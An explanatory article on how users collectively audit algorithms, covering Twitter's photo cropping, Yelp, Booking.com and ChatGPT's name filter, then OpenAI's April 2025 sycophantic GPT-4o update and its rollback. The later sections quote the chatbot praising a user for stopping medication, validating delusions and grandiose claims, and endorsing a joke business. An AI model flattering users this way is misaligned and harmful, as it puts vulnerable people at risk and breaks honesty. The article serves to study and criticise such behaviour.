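# How users collectively audit chatbots, and the 2025 rollback of a sycophantic GPT-4o

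## What does it mean for users to audit a chatbot?

During ordinary use, people sometimes find faults in a chatbot that the company's own tests missed. Some of them try to reproduce the fault, compare results with strangers and publish what they find. Researchers call this everyday algorithm auditing, and "user audit" is a convenient short form.

A small case from late 2024 shows most of what a user audit involves. Around 1 December, users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, noticed that it could not write the name David Mayer. The first reports came from Reddit, according to The Express Tribune's *Bizarre ChatGPT bug prevents its from mentioning the word ‘David Mayer’* (2024), and other people then typed the same request and got the same error. Posts collected by the broadcaster NDTV show that they also tried ciphers, riddles and tricks, without success. A few other names, including those of a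 law professor and an Australian mayor, also stopped the chatbot. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) that the fault affected only the consumer apps. The API, through which programmers send text directly to the model, worked normally, which suggested that the cause was a filter around the model rather than anything the model had learned.

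Users had found a real fault that anyone could repeat and that depended on particular names, but they could not determine its cause. Press coverage mentioned a theater professor called David Mayer, whose name a Chechen rebel on a watch list had once used as an alias, but OpenAI would not say whether the professor was connected to the fault. The company said only that a tool had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*. Asking ChatGPT about the fault did not help, because it answered that it could normally mention any name.

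### Audits by experts and audits by users

An algorithm audit examines a system's inputs and outputs to find out whether it behaves harmfully. The idea comes from the audit study, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers pairs of invented résumés with matching education and experience but different names, such as "Emily" and "Lakisha." A difference in the replies is enough evidence of discrimination, even if researchers don't know what the employers were thinking.

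In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed treating internet platforms the same way and described five designs. In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that companies would hand it over or that reading it would reveal much, since what a complex program does depends on the data it receives. In a noninvasive user audit, researchers survey people about their normal use of a platform or collect their queries and results. This doesn't interfere with the platform, but without random assignment it is hard to tell what caused a difference, and self-reports are unreliable. In a scraping audit, researchers send the platform repeated automated queries. In a sock puppet audit, they use programs that pose as users, which lets them vary one trait at a time. Both risk breaking a platform's terms of service and, in the United States,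 a computer-crime law. In a crowdsourced audit, hired people replace the sock puppets. Sandvig and colleagues thought this design the most promising of the five, and also imagined a version with volunteers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later drew up a similar list for regulators and added audits through an API.

In all of these, someone other than the user decides what to look for. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) gave a name to cases where users decide this themselves. It defined everyday algorithm auditing as the ways everyday users "detect, understand, and/or interrogate" problematic machine behavior through their day-to-day dealings with a system. The paper gathered fifteen examples, from image cropping on Twitter to credit limits on the Apple Card. They vary in how much technical expertise the users had, how much they worked together,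 and how much of the process arose without outside organizers.

They argue that such users should be taken seriously because experts have blind spots that more effort does not remove. One product team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system was labeling mosques and synagogues as "churches". To catch that error in advance, someone has to think of testing for it, and the people most likely to do so are those whose places of worship are mislabeled.

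Sandvig and colleagues, by contrast, had argued that one person's trial and error can reveal some harms, but that a platform that adapts to each user may treat the next person differently, and then only a systematic statistical study will show the pattern. The two positions are more compatible than they may seem. Individual users are good at noticing problems, but finding out how common a problem is and whom it affects requires results from many people. It is much less clear whether an unorganized crowd can supply those results in usable form.

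Most of the fifteen cases concern race, gender or sexual orientation, and Shen and colleagues were mainly thinking of social harms of that kind. A chatbot that flatters its users is a somewhat different target for an audit, because it may harm the users themselves, and they may enjoy the flattery.

### Where a user audit stops

Several other ways of involving the public resemble user audits, and each has a borderline case. Hired crowdworkers also test systems in large numbers, but someone else divides the work into tasks, often without telling them what the audit is for. ImageNet Roulette is a borderline case because its users didn't initiate the testing. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen built it as an online tool for testing an image-labeling model. But people chose which pictures to submit and argued about the results on social media, so Shen and colleagues count it as an everyday audit.

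Red teaming means that a company asks insiders or outside experts to try to make a model misbehave, usually before release. Google took a looser approach with AI Test Kitchen, an app in which it invited ordinary people to try experimental chatbots and report problems. Users chose what to type, but they had come to test. The invitation matters because it can let the company influence what people test. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed twelve practitioners at nine technology companies. Some said it was hard to guide users toward productive tests without steering them into the team's own blind spots.

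A bug bounty offers outsiders a reward for finding faults. Twitter ran one for bias in its cropping algorithm in 2021, and OpenAI later held a "Feedback Contest" for ChatGPT. The contest is harder to classify because OpenAI asked for bad outputs that people came across during ordinary use.

The programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labeled his Black friends as "gorillas". He acted alone, but Shen and colleagues still count this as a user audit because their scope includes anyone who notices a problem and draws attention to it. This seems right for a photo label, since the label stays in place and everyone can see what is wrong with it. A single odd reply from a chatbot is weaker evidence because of how these products work, so it makes sense to speak of a user audit only once somebody has questioned or tested the reply as well as posting it.

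### How a company trains and updates a chatbot

To build a chatbot, a company first pre-trains a language model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to predict which words are likely to come next. This model can continue a text but is not yet a usable assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later steps for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model further on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

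The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. In the simplest picture, it is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 1. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, the frank reply wins by 0.90 to 0.68. With equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 0.80 to 0.75, even though neither reply has changed and no one has decided to reward flattery.

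Rewards can also have unintended effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a mostly harmless example. ChatGPT had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI traced to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the signal tended to score replies containing these words higher than replies to the same problem without them. The habit then appeared in replies outside the Nerdy setting, probably partly because model-written text was reused as fine-tuning data. OpenAI first checked for the words after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar.

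A company can make some changes to a chatbot without training by rewriting its system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. It can do this at any time. OpenAI used such an instruction to reduce mentions of goblins in Codex, its coding tool, while the cause was still in the model.

Before an update goes out, OpenAI's staff talk to the new model, run safety checks, and run offline evaluations, which test it on fixed datasets. In an A/B test, a small share of users then gets the new model, and the company compares their behavior with that of everyone else. This comparison includes thumbs feedback, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to single responses, which can also serve as a reward signal in training. Thumbs feedback is by far the easiest way for users to tell the company what they think, but it is not an audit. It records whether a user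 liked one reply, without explaining why or testing whether the model would respond the same way again.

### What is different about chatbots

When Twitter cropped a photograph badly, every follower saw the crop, but a chatbot's reply appears only on the user's screen. It becomes evidence only if the user shows it to others. Expert auditors cannot see these conversations either. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends that auditors collect realistic prompts from a chatbot's actual users, and warns that existing collections of text will probably be inadequate, especially for longer conversations. The users of Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot, include schoolchildren, so asking them directly may not be feasible. Auditors can instead use posts on Reddit or X, but these show only what people chose to post.

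The replies also vary. In September 2025 many people asked ChatGPT whether there is a seahorse emoji. There isn't one, and the chatbot tended to reply with long loops of false starts. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* records a Reddit post of 6 September and a screenshot on X a few hours later. The loops differed from user to user: Futurism describes one that ran through dozens of emojis before settling on a dragon, and another that ran through hundreds. People still recognized the fault because it was conspicuous. A subtler one is easy to miss. If a chatbot misbehaves in one reply out of five, a person who tries the prompt once has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and ten people who each try it once have about an 11% chance of all missing it. Ten screenshots of the fault are weak evidence of how often it happens, since people who got a normal answer rarely post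 it.

Part of this variation is chance and part comes from the user. *PromptPET* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can all keep information from earlier sessions. The same prompt may therefore reach the model with quite different material around it. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) included these differences in its test by asking people to paste a set prompt into their own accounts, with whatever memory and custom instructions they had.

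Switching these features off does not remove the difficulty. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave identical prompts to seven systems from the three companies through both the API and the chat websites, with personalization disabled and a fresh chat each time. On average, the API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher in accuracy, and their repeated runs agreed 2.1 points more often. Adding publicly circulated system prompts did not reliably close the gap. The companies generally do not reveal which exact version of a model produced a given reply, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause. It is still a fairly strong reason to want evidence from the chat product itself, which users have.

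Users do not know which version they are testing, though. OpenAI says that it made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within a year of its launch. It says it did not proactively announce the one it withdrew in April 2025 because it expected the change to be subtle. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* describes the David Mayer fault as quietly fixed while other names still failed. An A/B test can also give two people different models at the same time. Wang and colleagues dealt with changes over time by submitting each prompt to all systems within seconds. Someone who tries a prompt from last week's Reddit thread has no such control. If they get a sensible answer, the original result may have been a fluke, the fault may depend on the first user's history, or the company may have fixed it since.

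### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Praising a good essay or confirming a correct date is not sycophancy. In its account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI uses the word for flattery and also for validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

Sycophancy covers three behaviors that users would detect in different ways. Agreement with a false claim is the easiest to detect. If a chatbot gives way when a user insists on a wrong date, the user can check the date in a reference book. Excessive praise is harder because no reference book rates the quality of a poem, but the user can submit the same poem as a stranger's work and see whether the chatbot praises it less. Validation of feelings or plans is the hardest, because sympathy is often the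 right response and the chatbot has heard only one side. If it applauds someone who writes in a rage that they will resign tonight, the reply may be bad advice, or the job may really be intolerable.

Researchers can test for some sycophancy without first deciding who is right. Wang and colleagues use a measure from the ELEPHANT benchmark, built on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The measure pairs each post with a version that reverses the writer's moral position. If a model sides with the writer both times, it is agreeing with whoever is writing rather than judging the facts of the conflict. A user with a real conflict could run the same check by writing out the other person's version, but would need some reason to doubt the first answer.

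## How do scattered users turn an odd output into a finding?

Most people who get a strange result from software ignore it. It becomes a finding only if someone shows it to others and someone works out what else could have caused it. Shen and colleagues divide this process into four phases, based mainly on four cases: two about photo cropping on Twitter, one about the review site Yelp and one about the hotel site Booking.com.

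An audit starts with initiation, when one or more people run into a problem, usually by accident. In the awareness-raising phase, they tell others, some of whom pass the news on or join in. Then comes hypothesizing and testing, in which people propose explanations and try inputs that could support or refute them. Remediation is whatever anyone then does about the problem, from press coverage and lawsuits to a change in the product. Sometimes users do this themselves. When TikTok users concluded that the app was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of color, some commented on those videos to increase their reach.

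An audit can skip phases, return to an earlier one or stop halfway. Shen and colleagues admit that the scheme is provisional. They began with well-known cases and searched the news and social media for more, so an audit that ended after one post was unlikely to enter their sample.

They also compare audits on three dimensions. The first is algorithmic expertise. Few of the business owners who investigated Yelp knew much about algorithms, whereas Latanya Sweeney, who found an ad about arrest records next to a search for her own name, was a professor of government and technology. The second is collectiveness, or how much users work together, regardless of how many there are. Many people noticed the fault on Booking.com, but they had almost no way to talk to each other. The third is organicness, or how far the audit runs without outside organizers, which can change during the audit. Joy Buolamwini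 began with face-analysis software that could not detect her face unless she wore a white mask, and later ran a formal audit of several commercial systems.

### Testing Twitter's photo crops

Twitter users carried out the audit of September 2020 together, with almost no outside direction. It began when Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted that the video service Zoom had failed to recognize a Black colleague's face. He attached a wide screenshot of the two of them side by side. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures to make a preview, and the preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. Shen and colleagues suspect that he was helped to notice this by already thinking about software that fails on dark skin.

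Madland posted the image again with the two men's positions reversed, and the preview still showed him. The software therefore wasn't just choosing the left or right side, at least for this picture. Its choice could still have depended on the lighting, the background, the size of each face or anything else that moved across with the two men.

Other users then made their own test images. The best-known one put Senator Mitch McConnell at one end of a long image and Barack Obama at the other. Testers left a large white gap between the faces so that the preview could show only one of them, as Li, Kingsley and colleagues describe in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on, so position could not explain the result here either. The test also showed that the effect was not limited to Madland, his colleague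 or a Zoom screenshot. But it still compared only two photographs, which differed in much more than skin color.

One of those differences was that McConnell wore a red tie and Obama a blue one. Someone suggested that the software was picking out red, so the tester swapped the ties, changing nothing else. McConnell appeared again. This ruled out the tie, but not the men's expressions, the contrast in their faces or the backgrounds. One user proposed a more direct experiment in which McConnell's face would be darkened and Obama's lightened. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs. An engineering lead at Twitter joined the discussion to say that the cropping did not use facial recognition. This helped people who were guessing at the mechanism, but software can treat faces unequally without recognizing them as faces.

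All these tests were weak because each provided only one example, even when the pair of photographs was carefully controlled. The software always cropped a given picture the same way, so posting it again added no information. At least one user said at the time that single examples could not establish a systematic bias. Another ran 92 trials with a research collection of standardized portraits. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points in either direction, so it could easily miss a modest bias. Against the portraits' plain white background, the crop favored Black faces over white ones, the opposite of what the viral pictures suggested.

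### What Twitter's own study found

Twitter's researchers studied the question on a larger scale. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) explains that the cropping software used a model of saliency, which is how likely people are to look at each part of a picture. The model scored every point on a grid, and the software placed the crop around the highest-scoring point.

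They collected photographs of celebrities and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings, they drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pairing, which brought the margin of error down to about one percentage point. Their standard was demographic parity: when the crop has room for only one of two people, each group should win about equally often. On their definition, group a is at a disadvantage against group b if

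P(focus on a) / P(focus on b) ≤ 1 − ε,

where ε is the amount of inequality one is prepared to tolerate. In the pairing of white women with Black men, the crop went to the woman 63.5% of the time. The ratio for Black men is therefore 0.365/0.635, or about 0.57, when parity would be 1.

Overall, the model strongly favored women over men and, to a smaller degree, white people over Black people. The users were right that there was a racial disparity, but readers of the viral threads could easily have thought that the crop always landed on the white face. Even when the choice was between a white woman and a Black man, it landed on the Black man more than a third of the time. The most widely shared tests compared men with men, so they could not have shown the larger gender disparity.

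The study also complicates the users' explanation. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining the two, the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the preference for white women over Black women shrank, so the rest of the picture evidently mattered. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out more, and Yee and colleagues suggest that the model responded to contrast. That would also fit the 92 trials on white backgrounds. They call the explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the disparity. Some users had already considered contrast, and Li and colleagues quote a tweet suggesting that the software favored the higher contrast in a light-skinned face.

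Yee and colleagues worked for Twitter, the company they were investigating, though they published their code, and the celebrity portraits they used are not a random sample of what people post. Their main finding went against Twitter, which had said it tested the cropping for bias before using it. Twitter apologized within days of Madland's tweet and removed the cropping algorithm in May 2021. The researchers had recommended getting rid of this kind of cropping anyway, partly because users had also complained of having no say over how their pictures appeared, a problem that measuring whether the algorithm treated groups equally could not address.

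### The complaint that few people joined

The same software had already drawn a complaint about gender. In January 2019 the technology site VentureBeat tweeted an article with a picture of two women and two men. A user pointed out that the preview showed the men's heads but cut off both women's, leaving their chests in view. Hardly anyone joined the discussion, and much of it was about whether Twitter or VentureBeat was to blame. When someone raised the issue again in September 2020, the tweet got over a thousand likes, but people still did very little testing.

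The people who started the two audits had similar numbers of followers, so audience size does not explain the difference in attention. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to racial bias in 2020. They also note that the racial tests were easy to imitate and vary, much like a meme. Anyone could put a face at each end of a long picture, but nobody had found an equally simple way to test the gender complaint. Shen and colleagues leave the question open, and a later thread on gender got considerably more attention.

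A complaint can be right even if it attracts little interest, but later evidence gave this one little support. Yee and colleagues examined 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, selected so that the body was likely to be visible and the head was not the only eye-catching part. At most three crops in each group missed the head, and those usually focused on something like the number on a sports jersey. A smaller sample of pictures with more exposed skin gave the same result. They describe this analysis as preliminary. It used pictures of individuals, while the original complaint was about four people in one frame, so it doesn't explain what happened to VentureBeat's picture, but it does make it unlikely that the model systematically focused its crops on women's bodies.

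### Attention without proof, and proof without attention

Yelp and Booking.com differ even more sharply in the attention they drew. From about 2011, small business owners suspected that Yelp hid their good reviews if they refused to buy advertising. Many said this had happened to them after a call from Yelp's sales staff. They compared experiences on Yelp's discussion forums, and reviewers visited businesses and posted reviews to see whether the reviews would appear. Others on the forums suggested a more innocent explanation, that Yelp's filter was more likely to hide reviews from people who had no profile picture, had few friends on the site or wrote very short or extreme reviews.

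These tests could not show which of the two explanations was right. Yelp filtered reviews for all sorts of businesses, so some owners would have lost good reviews soon after a sales call by coincidence, and those owners had the most reason to post about it. A fair test would have compared many businesses that bought advertising with similar ones that declined, before and after the call. The courts dismissed the owners' claims, and Shen and colleagues report that the bias was never proven. They also report almost 700 lawsuits, but the article they cite has "nearly 700 FTC complaints" in its title, so the figure probably refers to complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

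On Booking.com, guests rated several aspects of a hotel and the site calculated an overall score out of ten. Some unhappy guests chose the lowest option for everything, expecting a score of zero or one, and got 2.5. Anyone who entered the lowest ratings got the same result, so guests didn't have to rule out coincidence. They could also see the problem without knowing its cause, which some thought was an attempt to flatter mediocre hotels and others thought was a mistake. They had nowhere on the site to discuss it, so they warned each other in their hotel reviews. The case got little publicity, although a researcher who had noticed the problem as a guest later confirmed it in a formal audit. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves. Shen and colleagues think the users' complaints probably contributed.

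The publicity a complaint gets is therefore a poor guide to the strength of its evidence. The Yelp owners had their livelihoods at stake and a forum to complain in, which helps explain the publicity, but neither made their claim easier to test. The Booking.com guests had found a fault that anyone could check in a minute, but they had little reason to campaign about it.

### Who does the work

Li and colleagues studied what participants in such audits contribute, using tweets about four cases. The first was the cropping case. The second was ImageNet Roulette, an art project that labeled people's photographs. The third was the Apple Card, a credit card. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson had complained that his credit limit was twenty times his wife's. The fourth was Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs in the style of eighteenth-century European paintings and often made people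 of color look white. After filtering out irrelevant posts, the researchers had 17,984 tweets. They coded 1,800 tweets by hand for the role each one played, then trained a classifier on these to label the whole set.

Researchers distinguished five roles that tweets play in these audits. Hypothesizing tweets offer an explanation, and evidence tweets add a result or a personal experience. Amplification tweets spread information or bring in new people, and contextualization tweets connect the case to wider social or technical questions. Escalation tweets express an emotional reaction, often through a joke or an expletive.

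| Case | Tweets | Hypothesizing | Evidence | Amplification | Contextualization | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping | 11,323 | 5.7% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 8.1% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet Roulette | 2,813 | 0.1% | 52.4% | 30.6% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Portrait AI | 1,440 | 0.5% | 72.5% | 17.6% | 1.1% | 8.1% |
| Apple Card | 2,408 | 0.3% | 3.7% | 85.1% | 10.6% | 0.3% |

The percentages work out to somewhat more than a thousand evidence tweets each for the cropping case and Portrait AI. Twitter withdrew its cropping algorithm. Portrait AI's developer added an apology to the app's description and promised a fix, which had not arrived when Li and colleagues were writing. The Apple Card case produced fewer than a hundred evidence tweets, but several famous people joined in, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and a New York regulator announced an investigation within days. About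 a year and a half later, the regulator reported that it had found no illegal discrimination, but a TechCrunch journalist argued that its methods fell well short of a modern algorithm audit.

The label "evidence" is generous, because many people who posted their Portrait AI pictures were just showing them off, and the researchers analyzed only the text of the tweets, not the images. Still, given these numbers, the amount of evidence is unlikely to determine the response. Li and colleagues conclude that amplification and escalation seem especially important for getting companies and authorities to act. That's plausible, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of thousands of angry tweets from that of the press coverage or the celebrities, and the researchers acknowledge that their figures cannot establish causes.

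The median participant in every case posted only one tweet. In the cropping case, about 6% of the 10,160 participants, or some 600 people, posted more than once. The people who posted most were usually not the ones who reached the largest audience. In each of the three other cases, only one account was among both the ten most prolific and the ten most liked and retweeted.

The discussion was also fragmented. The Apple Card tweets were spread over 2,071 separate conversations, so someone could report a result without knowing that another person had already reported or refuted it. Shen and colleagues found the same problem in all their main cases. Nobody had an effective way to track which explanations people had proposed and which ones tests had eliminated, so a crowd could keep arguing about an explanation, such as the red tie, after ruling it out. Researchers have since built tools to help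 with this.

### What individual users notice

First, somebody has to notice that something is wrong. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) studied how people do this, with 23 participants chosen for their varied backgrounds. In an interview of about an hour, each participant thought aloud while using Google Images, first on searches the researchers expected to give biased results and then on searches of their own. For the next 14 days, participants kept a diary of possibly harmful behavior in any online system. Finally, groups of three to five met in four workshops to discuss some of the diary reports.

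The diaries produced 160 reports. Participants had come across 74 of the problems in ordinary use and had gone looking for the other 86. They received five dollars per report for up to six reports, so the total is weak evidence of how often people would report such problems unprompted. The reports also varied in quality. When the researchers selected reports for the workshops, they found that 77, just under half, described the problem as both harmful and related to an algorithm.

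What people found depended heavily on who they were. One participant, who mentioned being plus-size, noticed that pictures of a "group of people" showed little variety in body size. The same person looked up "gamer" after talking with a partner about how male the gaming community was. Others drew on films and the news. This supports the argument that users can find things experts overlook, but it also means a group of users has its own blind spots. No volunteer called themselves very conservative, for example, and men were harder to recruit than women.

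Recognizing harm was harder than noticing a pattern. One participant thought the results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while another saw no variety in skin tone. Some people thought it was fair for a search for "professor" to show mostly white men if most professors were white men. DeVos and colleagues also saw signs of confirmation bias. Some participants searched for a term because they expected biased results, found little evidence of bias, and still concluded that they had been right.

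The more careful participants made comparisons. One searched for "good neighborhood" and then for "bad neighborhood," and others tested whether Google Images would show a man nagging as readily as a woman. The page layout made this easier because it shows a grid of results at once, so users can quickly see both a skewed distribution and a single picture that breaks the pattern.

In the workshops, people judging strangers' reports soon found that they needed more information. One participant wondered whether a report about pictures of pierced ears showed search results or an advertisement from a company that sold that style of earring. Another group discussed a claim that YouTube kept recommending videos by and for men to someone learning game design. They wanted to know whether the user had personalized ads switched on, what they had searched for before and whether they had been in incognito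 mode. These details were not in the report, so the group could not tell whether YouTube treated everyone this way or had adapted to one person.

### What carries over to chatbots

Much of the Twitter method works for chatbots. A prompt is as easy to copy as a photograph, and other people can change one thing in it and post what happens. For example, a user can submit the same poem once as their own work and once as a stranger's, much as Twitter users swapped the ties. A screenshot of a ridiculous reply can also spread quickly, and it encourages people to try their own versions, as the long picture with two faces did.

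A tester learns much less from a single trial of a chatbot. Swapping the ties once was enough to settle whether they affected the crop of that picture, but a chatbot's reply is only one of many it could have given. Suppose a chatbot gushes in half of its replies to poems, whoever wrote them. If a user submits the same poem once as their own and once as a stranger's, there is still a one in four chance that only the first reply will gush, which would look like flattery of the author. Repeating the test makes chance a less likely explanation. If all five replies gush when the poem is presented as the user's own and none of five do when it is presented as a stranger's, chance alone would produce that result about once in a thousand attempts. Few people who post screenshots repeat their tests, and nothing in a chat window encourages them to, since they see only one reply at a time.

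A screenshot can also leave out earlier messages. If a user had told the chatbot to praise everything extravagantly or to play a character, a cropped image of the last reply won't show that instruction. The workshop group's questions about YouTube apply here too, because stored memories and custom instructions can also shape a reply. A link to the whole conversation is better evidence because readers can see the exchange from the beginning, but it usually leaves out the memories, the custom instructions and the company's system prompt.

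Shen and colleagues distinguish between problems that a single instance can establish and problems that require a comparison. If a chatbot encourages someone to do something dangerous, one authentic, uncut conversation is enough to justify a complaint, because a chatbot should never do that. Showing that a chatbot flatters people more than it did last week requires many replies from both versions, and the company may have withdrawn the old one by the time users become suspicious.

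## What happened to GPT-4o in April 2025?

In late April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that praised and agreed with people far more readily. Users who suspected a change could compare the new version only with their memory of the old one, but many complained. Three days after the rollout began, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt, and two days after that it had restored an earlier version for everyone.

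### Complaints before the update

ChatGPT already had a reputation for flattery. The engineer Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had been making fun of this tendency in OpenAI's models for months. He had earlier advised users who wanted an honest opinion of their work to pretend it was someone else's. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) quotes a post from 18 April, six days before the rollout, in which Craig Weiss called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot’s relentlessly positive tone* (2025) had reported users' complaints by 21 April.

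Some of these people were probably reacting to the previous update. eWeek traces the problem to a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 27 March, and Vox's *When an AI tells you you’re perfect* (2025) says that people had noticed excessive flattery after that release. Weiss's "suddenly" doesn't fit either update well, since he wrote three weeks after one and six days before the other. He may have been slow to notice the change, or he may have been in the small group that received the April version early as part of OpenAI's A/B test, but neither he nor his readers had any way to find out.

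### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". The technology site BGR asked what objective tests could measure such claims. OpenAI later admitted that its release notes did little to explain the changes.

Complaints spread over the weekend. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a user listed the titles of six top Reddit posts from the previous 12 hours, including "Is ChatGPT love bombing me?" and "Oh God Please Stop This". The second seems to match a complaint in Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* that ChatGPT had told a user "you just said something deep as hell without flinching". One participant in the thread wanted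 OpenAI to fix the model first thing on Monday.

Altman responded on X late on Sunday 27 April that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", although parts of it were very good. He promised some fixes that day and more during the week. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at the company, announced the change on Monday, and VentureBeat (2025) quoted him as saying that GPT-4o should now be "slightly better". OpenAI later wrote that it had made the change to reduce much of the negative impact quickly, but neither statement included measurements.

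On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began replacing the new model with an earlier one. It spread the change over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. On Tuesday afternoon, Altman said that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, hopefully the same day (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). All users had the older version by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). OpenAI published a short explanation that night, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a much longer one on 2 May.

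It is less clear when OpenAI decided on a rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times. They report that by Sunday the company had decided to replace the update, known internally as HH, with a version from late March called GG. But Altman's post on Sunday and McLaughlin's on Monday promised fixes and gradual improvement without mentioning a rollback. Either the company kept its decision quiet for a day or two, or it first hoped to repair HH and then changed its mind.

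GG was one of the versions Altman had just called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery by restoring a model that had already drawn complaints.

### What users posted

In one widely circulated example, a Reddit user jokingly asked ChatGPT about a business that would sell literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius and recommended investing $30,000. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the reply, which praised the product as "performance art disguised as a gag gift". The user shared the prompt, so anyone could have repeated the test while the update was live, but neither Willison nor a later VentureBeat article (2025) mentions anyone repeating it.

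Josh Whiton, a self-described AI philosopher, asked ChatGPT about his IQ in misspelled, ungrammatical English. ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145 and added that comparing him to most people was almost an insult. Whiton's post was closer to an experiment than most of the others, because his question itself contained evidence against a flattering answer. But he posted only one reply. He would have had to ask in careful English as well to find out whether the bad spelling made any difference.

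Two examples involved people who said they were giving up medication. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT that he was going to stop taking his medication and received a reply that began "I am so proud of you". On Monday an X account called AISafetyMemes, which often criticizes AI, posted a more alarming example. The user in this one claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." VentureBeat called this an example prompt and later said that the user was only pretending to have delusions. ChatGPT had no way to detect the pretense, so the reply is still alarming, but it is evidence of what the model would write, not of harm to a real patient.

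These two replies are the closest the press coverage comes to a reproduction. The prompts covered the same subject in different words, and both drew praise for a dangerous decision. They are not fully independent, though, since whoever wrote the second prompt may have seen the first.

Users who claimed to be divine got similar replies. Nolan describes a screenshot on X in which a user claims to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT replies that they are "stepping into something very big". According to one Reddit title in the forum thread, GPT-4o accepted the poster as a prophet sent by God in fewer than six messages. The two posts may show the same conversation. A user can lead the chatbot somewhat even in a few messages, so the last reply alone doesn't show how readily it agreed.

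A participant in the forum thread tried to defend this behavior by pasting in ChatGPT's own explanation of it. According to this explanation, the prophet reply came from new "sensitivity models" that made ChatGPT gentle with sincere people. Others in the thread called the post spam. The explanation was not evidence of how OpenAI had built the update, since chatbots readily invent such explanations, but it was right that readers had not seen the full conversation.

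The most serious claim came from the X account IndieQuickTake, which posted several screenshots of an exchange that the user said ended with "an open endorsement for engaging in terrorism". This claim is among the hardest to assess because VentureBeat reported the user's description but did not say how the exchange began or whether anyone had reproduced it.

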